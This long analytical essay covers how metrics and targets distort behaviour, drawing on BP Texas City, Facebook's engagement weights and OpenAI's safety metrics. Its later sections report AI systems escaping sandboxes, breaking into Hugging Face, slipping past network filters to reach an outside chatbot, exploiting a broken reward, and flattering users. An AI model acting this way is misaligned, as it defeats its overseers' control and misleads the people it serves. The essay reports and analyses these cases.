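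Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) replied in *Goals Gone Wild* that managers prescribe goals too freely. In the early 1990s, for example, the department store chain Sears gave its car repair staff a sales goal of $147 an hour. Staff responded by overcharging customers and making unnecessary repairs. The critics also blame goals for excessive risk-taking, poorer learning and a loss of interest in the work itself. Locke and Latham objected that this case relied too heavily on anecdotes.

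The objection is partly right, since a list of scandals can't show how often goals go wrong. But much of the research that Locke and Latham rely on measures only whether people did more of what the goal specified. Sears's goal would have counted as a success by that measure, because its staff probably did sell more repairs. Both sides could therefore be right about what they studied. To find out whether a target does good overall, researchers also have to check its effects on the things it didn't cover. Propper and colleagues tried to do this for English hospitals, and their results were fairly favorable to the target.

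### Forgetting that the metric is a proxy

A person can lose sight of a metric's purpose without neglecting other work or falsifying anything. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this surrogation in *Lost in Translation*. Suppose a company wants satisfied customers and tracks satisfaction with a survey. A manager who surrogates treats the survey score as satisfaction itself rather than a rough indication of it. If the company could improve either the score or the service, this manager wouldn't see these as different choices.

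Choi and colleagues explain surrogation through attribute substitution, a psychological theory that people faced with a difficult question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager asked whether customers are satisfied might instead answer what last month's score was. In two experiments, people surrogated most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal. They surrogated less when it depended on several measures of the same goal, perhaps because seeing the measures disagree reminded them that no measure is the goal itself.

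Surrogation is hard to distinguish from self-interest in practice. A manager with a bonus for survey scores will chase the score whether or not they confuse it with satisfaction. One way to tell them apart is to remove the bonus. A manager who only wanted the money should then lose interest in the score, while one who has surrogated will keep using it to judge how the business is doing.

*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), a follow-up by the same researchers, examined whether involving managers in strategy reduces surrogation. People who helped choose the strategy surrogated less afterward. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it had no such effect, which surprised the researchers. If that result holds in real companies, a workshop where staff discuss the purpose behind a north star metric may do little to reduce surrogation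 unless they also have some power over the decision.

Later work broadly supports the link with pay. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, recruited 80 people online to act as managers. Those with performance pay surrogated more than those with fixed pay. Whether the company's culture was described as controlling or flexible made no difference, but reading a short description is very different from spending years in a workplace, so this is weak evidence about real cultures. In a brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, longer response times and greater brain activity were associated with less surrogation, which is consistent with people surrogating when they answer quickly and without much thought.

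All of this evidence comes from experiments with simplified business decisions, so it can't show how common surrogation is among executives who have run a product for years. Those executives know their metrics' faults better than any participant does, but they also see the same few numbers every morning and rarely see the goal itself.

### A fine for late parents

A reward or penalty can also backfire when people already had other reasons to do the right thing. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied day-care centers in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. Then six of the ten centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents eventually almost doubled. After 12 weeks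 the centers dropped the fine, but parents were still late as often as they had been while it was in place.

The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine made lateness feel like a service they could buy. Economists call this loss of inner motivation crowding out. It can be written as a comparison of costs:

- before the fine, cost of being late = guilt
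- after the fine, cost of being late = fine + remaining guilt

Suppose a parent would pay 30 shekels to avoid the guilt of being late, but only 5 once there is a fine. With a 10-shekel fine, the total cost of being late drops from 30 shekels to 15, so lateness becomes more attractive. A 50-shekel fine would raise the total to 55 and probably work. The equation also explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, if the guilt didn't come back.

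Gneezy and Rustichini also consider an explanation that doesn't involve a change in parents' sense of duty. Parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the center would turn their child away. They would have inferred from the small fine that nothing worse was coming.

The result may not generalize. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2019) described a similar situation to people in online surveys and asked how they would behave. Fines reduced the lateness people expected of themselves, and the researchers did not find the predicted shift in moral concern. People may not predict their own behavior accurately, so a survey can't overturn a field experiment. But the field experiment involved only ten centers in one country, so it doesn't show that every fine or bonus has this effect.

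Crowding out could matter for safety because some safety work depends on people who raise concerns without reward, as OpenAI's Model Behavior team did about HH. If a company paid staff for each concern, they might raise more of them, or they might come to see raising concerns as something they do for the bonus. The evidence about day-care parents comes from too different a setting to show which is more likely.

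### Where AI companies are exposed

The cases suggest that gaming is most likely when the stakes are high, the measure is narrow, nobody audits it properly and the real goal is hard to observe. Some of these conditions apply more clearly than others to a company that makes a consumer chatbot.

The business stakes are high, especially for OpenAI as it prepares to list its shares. It is less clear how its growth and revenue targets affect individual employees, because OpenAI has not published how far pay or promotion depends on its metrics. By contrast, English hospital managers knew they could lose their jobs over a target, and Wells Fargo's branch staff worked under constant pressure to sell.

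OpenAI uses a single metric as its north star, and the experiments on surrogation suggest that relying on one metric is risky if pay depends on it. OpenAI considers many more measures when making launch decisions, but it still based its decision on HH on a few of them.

Crude falsification is harder at AI companies than it was at English hospitals. Software logs when someone opens a chatbot, and an employee can't quietly change the time as an ambulance dispatcher could. Companies have more freedom in how they define a metric, as with Grok's broad count of monthly users. Outside checks are also scarce. OpenAI now owns the company it hired to measure ChatGPT's use, and by July 2025 no outsiders had verified OpenAI's fixes for sycophancy. Neither fact is evidence that OpenAI's numbers are wrong, but outsiders have to rely more on the company's word.

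A trained model can also exploit a badly designed score even when no employee means to cheat, as Cursor's coding agent did with its broken tool calls. An auditor who checked only whether the company had calculated the reward correctly would have missed the problem.

The condition that holds most clearly is that the goal is hard to observe. OpenAI can't easily tell whether people got what they came to ChatGPT for, and Anthropic's data suggest that people can give higher ratings to conversations that mislead them. Someone misled by a chatbot may not know that anything went wrong, whereas a hospital patient knows that they are waiting.

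## What happened to safety metrics beside growth targets in other industries?

An oil refinery can run badly maintained equipment for years without a serious accident, so its managers need to measure the risk of an accident as well as count injuries. BP's managers in Texas City, Texas, had both kinds of measure, but in the two years before a fatal explosion there, the only safety measure in the site's bonus plan was an injury rate.

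### A "best ever" injury rate at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling vehicle probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). On the Board's recommendation, BP set up an independent inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel.

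Both inquiries distinguished between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare but can kill many people at once. BP relied mainly on a standard measure of personal safety:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a site with 2,000 workers and 40 injuries a year has a rate of 2 injuries per 200,000 hours. If the site halves its injuries by preventing cuts and sprains, the rate falls to 1, even if corroded pipes have meanwhile raised the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25. In most years nothing explodes, so the injury rate doesn't reflect the higher risk.

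BP's bonus plan gave cost categories 50% of the weight and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure in the plan, so process safety had no weight. Swapping the two percentages would have given managers a much stronger reason to prevent falls, but still no financial reason to replace a corroded pipe. The official injury rate also excludes deaths, so the three people killed at the refinery in 2004 didn't count against it. Deaths did count in managers' separate performance contracts, where health, safety and the environment together usually had less than 20% of the weight.

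In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business, but process safety was getting worse. Leaks and other accidental releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, an increase of 52%. The refinery's process safety group also tracked whether staff completed the repairs and other actions that safety reviews had called for. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The group's manager said the fall began after BP removed this measure from the bonus formula in 2003.

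That looks like effort substitution, but the refinery was also short of staff and money, so the bonus change may explain only part of the fall. The two inquiries also disagree about whether BP's refining bonuses had ever included process safety targets. The Baker Panel wrote that they never had, while the Board relied on the site's process safety manager, who was closer to the events.

BP's executives seem to have trusted the injury rate as a measure of safety. They considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because injuries were falling, and they raised the site's bonus scores after the year in which three people died there. On March 17, 2005, the week before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever." A business plan dated two days earlier warned that the site would probably kill someone within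 12 to 18 months.

This was surrogation outside the laboratory, and BP had good reason to know better. After three accidents at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, a BP task force concluded that the company had "unofficially sacrificed" safety to cost reductions. In 2004 three BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published the lessons from Grangemouth. They wrote that days away from work were a poor guide to process safety and that companies needed separate indicators for major hazards.

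The role of cost targets in the explosion is more contested. In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut cash costs by 25%. Texas City came close to that target, with cuts that included maintenance, inspection staff and training. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety, and a spokesman pointed out that the company's own accident investigation had not listed them as a root cause. The Baker Panel did not have enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety.

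But an internal BP analysis from 2002 had clearly linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of lower maintenance spending. BP's executives proposed another 25% cut for 2005. The refinery's leader argued that this was too deep, and got less than half of it restored. Even if nobody at BP ever decided to trade lives for money, the evidence is strong that cost pressure made the refinery more dangerous.

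### Thirty points for a comment at Facebook

While BP's safety measure covered the wrong kind of accident, Facebook's problem began with a metric it had introduced partly for its users' benefit. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would help people interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos, which research had linked to poorer well-being. He expected people to spend less time on the site. Citing internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had been falling and staff feared people might eventually leave.

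The new metric was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were. It had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and used the answers to adjust some of the weights, according to KEYT.

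Suppose one post gets 1,000 likes. Another gets 200 likes, 100 angry reactions and 20 long comments from people arguing. Before the multipliers, the first earns 1,000 points and the second earns 200 + 500 + 600 = 1,300, although only about a third as many people may have responded to it.

The change worked by Facebook's measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as Zuckerberg had predicted, comments declined more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But many users told Facebook in surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that the metric rewarded divisive posts. BuzzFeed depended on traffic from Facebook, so he had a commercial interest, but Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion after finding that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among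 reshared posts. One political party in Poland told Facebook that the change had led it to make 80% of its posts negative, up from half.

Facebook's integrity teams, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of posts, proposed several fixes. One was to reduce the boost that the formula gave to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. In early tests, doing this for posts about health and civic issues cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. The integrity staff then asked to extend it to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who presented the plan to Zuckerberg, wrote afterward that he was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

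That rule made engagement a guardrail metric, so staff who wanted to reduce misinformation had to show that their changes wouldn't harm engagement. Hagey and Horwitz describe no matching limit on how much misinformation could spread because of changes that raised engagement. Facebook began to expand similar changes for political posts in August 2021, more than a year later.

The angry reaction took about as long. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew it were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, traced its weight through internal documents:

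| Date | Weight of "angry" | Weight of "love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 likes | 5 likes |
| 2018 | 4 likes | 4 likes |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 likes | 1.5 likes |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 likes |

In 2019, staff had proposed treating the emotions differently, but managers cancelled a worldwide change at the last minute. One employee later wrote that caution had won. As some staff argued at the time, anger isn't always a sign of a bad post, because people also express it to protest against corrupt governments.

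After managers had hesitated for more than a year, Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero. Users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on the site didn't change. One reason may be that the angry reaction was rare. People clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have produced less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. Their weight made little difference to most posts, but a large difference to posts that made many people angry.

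That result covers one change and doesn't show that Facebook could have made every fix without reducing engagement. If cutting the boost for reshares had clearly reduced comments, Facebook would have had to decide how much engagement to give up for a drop in misinformation.

The integrity teams also discovered that one of their tools failed on the posts the algorithm was promoting most. Facebook could demote a harmful post by halving its ranking score, which worked on ordinary posts. The average post scored a few hundred, but the formula had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as much as a billion. After a demotion, a post with a billion points still had 500 million and stayed at the top of people's feeds.

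Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, so a ranking change could not have caused them. But its data scientists had claimed only that the formula rewarded outrage. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people would find ways to exploit any optimization and that the integrity team existed to deal with this. His defense is partly reasonable, but in 2020 the integrity team needed approval from executives who were also protecting the metric.

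### Two verdicts against Meta in 2026

Meta, Facebook's parent company, had to defend its internal records in court in 2026. In March, a New Mexico jury found that the company had broken state consumer protection law by hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about their effects on children's mental health, according to AP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). The jury set penalties of $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, the ABA Journal (2026) reported.

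A lawyer for New Mexico argued that Meta designed its algorithms for "engagement and time spent for kids" (PBS, *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*). Meta said it had been open about the risks and kept improving its safeguards (DRG News, 2026). TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026) reported that the company would appeal.

The verdicts add little to what is known about MSI itself, because the New Mexico case was largely about what Meta told the public, and the jurors didn't have to decide whether Meta had rejected a particular safety fix because of a particular metric. They do show that a company's internal warnings can later cost it money, though $375 million is less than Facebook's average revenue for two days in 2020.

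### Injuries when profits are tight

The BP and Facebook cases are well known because things went wrong, so they can't show how often financial goals harm safety. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at many American companies, grouped by whether their profits met stock analysts' forecasts and by how much. Firms that met or just beat the forecast had higher injury rates than those that missed it or beat it comfortably. The difference was roughly 12%, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Says Managers May Compromise Safety Due to Earnings Expectations*. For example, if similar firms had 5 injuries per 100 workers, firms that met or just beat the forecast would have had about 5.6.

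The peak in injuries at firms just above their forecasts suggests that some managers were straining to reach them, much as the spike in ambulance response times at eight minutes suggested that records had been altered. If financial trouble alone caused injuries, the firms that missed their forecasts should have had the most. Caskey and Ozel also found that the extra injuries accompanied heavier workloads and unusually large cuts in discretionary spending. The comparison may understate the effect, because firms that cut corners on safety and still missed their forecasts are counted in the group with fewer injuries. But the result is a correlation, and some other trait of firms that land just above a forecast could explain part of it.

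*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that workplace injuries fell after private equity firms bought publicly traded companies, although many people expect such buyers to cut spending on safety. It used official injury records for 244 of these buyouts between 1997 and 2007 to compare the change in injuries at the companies' workplaces with the change at workplaces of similar size in the same industries. After the buyouts, yearly injuries per 100 employees fell by 0.74 to 1.00 more than at the comparison workplaces, or 11% to 15% of the earlier rate. The fall began in the second year and lasted until at least the fourth.

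Government inspectors who arrived without notice also found fewer safety violations, which suggests that workers weren't just reporting fewer injuries to their new bosses. The companies also don't seem to have just cut dangerous jobs, since the job losses were concentrated at safer workplaces.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. The improvement was larger at firms that showed signs of pressure for short-term results, which would fit Caskey and Ozel's findings. In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues tied it to relief from that pressure and reported no decline in injury rates at companies that had already been private. In the published version, they call this explanation speculative. Executives they interviewed also mentioned closer monitoring and a renewed focus on the main business. The new owners still wanted profits, and companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely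 to return to the stock market, usually the most profitable way for the owners to sell. The study is therefore better evidence that financial goals and safety can go together under some owners than that profit-seeking is harmful in itself.

The buyout study used the number of analysts following a company as one sign of short-term pressure. But *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, by Bradley, Mao and Zhang, found that companies with more analyst coverage had fewer injuries and invested more in safety. Analysts can push a company to meet a forecast and also notice when it neglects its workers, so their number alone is a poor measure of pressure.

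All three studies rely on counts of ordinary workplace injuries, the kind of data that reassured BP's executives. The studies therefore can't show whether financial pressure makes a rare disaster more likely.

### Paying managers for safety

Companies can try to offset financial pressure by tying pay to safety, but there is little direct evidence that this works. Bradley and colleagues found that companies with more analyst coverage were more likely to put safety clauses in their chief executives' contracts. Those companies also spent more on safety, so the finding doesn't show whether the clauses prevented any injuries.

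BP's record shows several ways safety-linked pay can fail. Texas City's bonus plan rewarded safety using a measure that left out the refinery's greatest danger. Rewarding low accident counts can also discourage people from reporting accidents. After a fire in 2004, BP's investigators wrote that the site's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes", and according to the 2005 business plan, staff weren't reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

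Process safety experts recommend also measuring preventive work, such as whether staff inspect equipment on time. These measures change long before an accident happens, so a manager's pay can depend on them every year. People can game these measures too. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that before the explosion, staff had checked off critical steps in the startup procedure without completing them.

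Penalties after a disaster are easier to justify but come too late for the victims. BP's chief executive received a 40% smaller bonus for 2005 than for 2004, although the company had its best financial results ever. The Baker Panel inferred that the explosion was at least part of the reason. Senior refining executives received 13% less on average than their peers in BP's other divisions. At the refinery, BP fired six people, all hourly workers or low-level supervisors, and put the plant manager on paid leave.

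Managers at the Texas City refinery had some reason to give less weight to a future disaster. Consultants who surveyed the site in late 2004 found that injuries and budgets affected managers while they were still in the job, while the results of poor maintenance might come "on someone else's watch." The refinery had nine plant managers between 1997 and the Baker Panel's inquiry. A manager who expects to leave within two years loses little financially by postponing a repair that can probably wait five.

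### Where safety fared better

Another BP refinery, Cherry Point in Washington State, had a much stronger safety culture. The Baker Panel surveyed workers at all five of BP's American refineries in 2006. The table shows the share of employees in jobs related to process safety who answered favorably.

| View of the refinery | Texas City | Cherry Point |
|---|---|---|
| It encourages people to raise process safety concerns | 72% | 95% |
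| Workers bother to report minor process incidents | 47% | 77% |
| Short-term financial goals don't compromise process safety | 56% | 83% |

Cherry Point reported one major incident between 2000 and 2005, compared with 14 at Texas City, which was a larger and more complex plant. The panel pointed to Cherry Point's small, stable workforce, which trusted its managers. Cherry Point also had a safety committee of 60 volunteers, including contractors and hourly workers, who met for a full day each month. The committee had a budget of $500,000, later raised to $750,000, and could fix some problems without first having to justify the cost. Bonuses don't explain the difference between the plants, since the panel found no process safety targets in BP's refining pay plans at either site.

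The panel couldn't separate the effect of the committee from the effects of the refinery's size and remote location. Cherry Point also faced the usual pressures. Only 49% of its maintenance technicians disagreed that process safety came second to production in their work group.

Individual managers sometimes protected safety by refusing an order. When BP demanded the 25% cut in 1999, the head of one refinery considered it unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make the full cut. This protection depended on one person's willingness to defy the company, so other refineries couldn't count on it.

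Outside rules can protect safety without such courage. The Baker Panel noted that the airline and nuclear power industries restricted working hours, but it knew of no industry norm for overtime at refineries. In the first half of 2006, more than a year after the explosion, some hourly workers at Texas City still worked more overtime than regular hours. A legal limit on pilots' hours applies no matter how much an airline wants to fly, and its competitors face the same cost.

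Aviation also has a way to reduce the fear of reporting. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes names before sharing the reports. Similar reports could have taught managers at Texas City a great deal. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge, and operators hadn't reported it. The accident that killed 15 people was a more severe case of the same problem.

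Large enough fines and lawsuits can make safety a financial goal. The federal workplace safety regulator fined BP $50.6 million over Texas City, a record at the time, according to the essay *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019). The refinery had earned more than $1 billion in 2004. BP also committed at least $500 million to safety improvements at the plant, which would have mattered more to its budget than the fine.

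### How far the pattern goes

At both BP and Facebook, staff identified the danger and told senior managers well before the company acted. More measurement alone wouldn't have been enough, because internal reports already covered the leaks at Texas City and the misinformation attached to angry reactions. Those reports influenced decisions less than the figures for costs, injuries or engagement did. The bank supervisors who chose their own scorecard weights had also favored financial measures.

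Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. After a refinery explodes, investigators search its files for predictions of an explosion, but managers at many safe refineries have probably read alarming memos too. Companies that acted on a warning in time seldom face a federal inquiry or a leak to the Wall Street Journal, so successes are harder to find. The buyout study and Cherry Point are useful partly because they show that safety can hold up, or improve, in companies that also pursue profit.

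AI companies may not follow the same course, but the two cases suggest different reasons for concern. A refinery's safety depends on equipment that decays slowly, and BP couldn't have run an experiment to find out which neglected repair would cause an explosion. A chatbot is more like Facebook's feed, because a company can change it for some users and see within weeks how engagement and any harm it measures respond. Facebook could run such tests throughout, and its staff suspected early on that the emoji weights could promote abuse and clickbait. But its managers kept the extra weight on anger for about three years before learning that they could remove it without reducing users' activity.

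## Have safety metrics changed what AI companies release?

AI companies have measured more kinds of harm since 2025. How much a safety metric can change a release depends on what the company does when the result is bad. The table sorts some of OpenAI's metrics by that response.

| Power | Effect of a bad result | Example at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Launch gate | The model waits until the company has fixed the problem | Safeguards for models that could carry out major cyberattacks |
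| Weighed | It counts against the release, but good results elsewhere can outweigh it | Experts' impressions of GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| Watched | Staff learn of the problem, with no agreed consequence | The estimated share of users who show signs of psychosis |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for severe risks, sets the strongest conditions on release. If a model reaches a level of dangerous capability called High, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the next level, Critical, the company also needs safeguards during development. However, people decide what counts as sufficient. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

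Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

### A less agreeable ChatGPT

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 was also less sycophantic and gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often.

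Outside experts agreed that GPT-5 was safer. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, worked with a team of Stanford psychiatrists to compare the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition instead of just recommending a crisis line. But it couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had studied ChatGPT's emotional effects with OpenAI also found a large improvement in simulated crises, though GPT-5 still responded poorly when people described feeling addicted to a chatbot.

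In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the share of answers in difficult conversations that were scored as acceptable in an automated test, and how many fewer bad answers clinicians found from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

| Subject | Earlier GPT-5, automated test | Updated GPT-5, automated test | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
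|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The jump from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates the progress. OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly. It also trained and graded the new model using the same written definitions of a good answer. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, although any two clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of answers. Even a 39% reduction in bad answers would matter a great deal to users in a crisis.

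OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the baseline safety tests for every future model. It didn't publish a score that would stop a release, so outsiders can't tell whether failing these tests blocks a launch or whether managers weigh the results against other results.

OpenAI has also worked on risks that become clear only over many messages, using a feature it calls safety summaries. It reports that in everyday chats users had no meaningful preference between answers produced with and without the summaries, so safety and popularity didn't conflict in this case. The comparison checked whether the feature made ordinary answers less popular, much as Facebook checked its misinformation fixes against engagement, and did not measure whether the feature protects anyone.

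### Counting people in distress

Along with the test results, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users might be in trouble. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people fall into more than one group. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

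Conditions this rare are hard to count. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users. For every million users, it would flag 630 correctly and 999 by mistake, so the company would report a rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in method can change its numbers significantly.

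Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. This estimate measures something different from the share of users who show signs of psychosis in a particular week. Someone who shows no signs that week can still be prone to delusions, and may be more vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with everything.

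The estimates don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's mental health worse, since people also have crises without it. OpenAI could test this by comparing similar users given different versions of the model. Tracking the rate across releases would be easier, but OpenAI warns that its later figures may not be comparable with these.

### "Code Orange"

That same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent an urgent message to all employees declaring a "Code Orange". Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

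This is the clearest evidence that OpenAI's managers saw a conflict between a safer model and growth, but it is weaker evidence that they gave up safety for growth. A team could raise daily use by making ChatGPT faster or more capable, and OpenAI released its improvements for people in distress that same month. However, the growth goal had a numerical target and a deadline. The reporters don't mention a similar goal for emotional reliance, though they describe only one of the memo's goals.

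In mid-October, as OpenAI tried to win back people who found GPT-5 cold, Sam Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers could choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky", and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement" and still treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

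A model can have a warmer tone without being more dangerous. In a sample answer that OpenAI published, ChatGPT speaks gently to a frightened user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts, but tells them plainly that this is impossible. The danger is that a team trying to make a model more likable will also make it more inclined to agree with users, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI now has tests that could detect this, but their value depends on whether managers would delay a popular model that did badly on them.

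### The end of GPT-4o

After protests over GPT-5, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers and said OpenAI would consider how many people used the older model in deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). By that account, the company planned to base the decision on usage rather than a safety test.

GPT-4o stayed available for another six months. In the meantime, OpenAI reduced the danger by switching sensitive conversations to safer models, sometimes overriding the customer's choice. It set GPT-4o's retirement for February 13, 2026, and said that 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the 0.1% refers to weekly users, the number would be closer to 800,000.

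Many of the remaining users were deeply attached to GPT-4o. They complained that GPT-5.2 had extra guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o, and some tried to build their own copies of it. One psychologist said losing the model could feel like losing a friend. So retiring GPT-4o may have hurt some vulnerable people, even if it protected others.

OpenAI risked losing few users by retiring GPT-4o, because almost everyone had already moved to another model. The company had also designed the replacements with GPT-4o's popularity in mind, giving users settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Permanently removing GPT-4o in August 2025, when many more people wanted it, would have been much stronger evidence that OpenAI was willing to lose users for safety.

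### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI's rules for severe risks had larger effects in 2026. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, a research model escaped the systems meant to keep it off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading AI company slowed down because of its own model's abilities.

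OpenAI halted Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research." Part of that burden is permanent, since monitoring takes about 20 additional units of computing power for every 100 that the monitored models use.

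On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards. This requirement didn't keep Astra off the market for long. By September 11, customers were using it so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The framework allows a release once the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI judged its own safeguards, and the public can't easily check whether five weeks was long enough to build them.

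The second pause came in September. An AI agent was practicing search tasks with a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. In August the company had told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious security breach within 30 minutes. If OpenAI's systems classified this alert as a possible serious breach, the company responded far too slowly.

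OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until October 1. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on several US government websites.

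### Safety cases

OpenAI attributed the September pause to a false assumption in its safety case, which differs from how it usually weighs test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. According to the company's explanation, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the first assumption was false.

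With a weighted score, a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another. If OpenAI had scored its network security and its monitoring out of 100 and averaged them, scores of 60 and 100 would still have produced an acceptable-looking 80. In a safety case, each assumption supports the conclusion, so if one fails, the company can't offset it with a good result elsewhere and has to repair the argument or stop.

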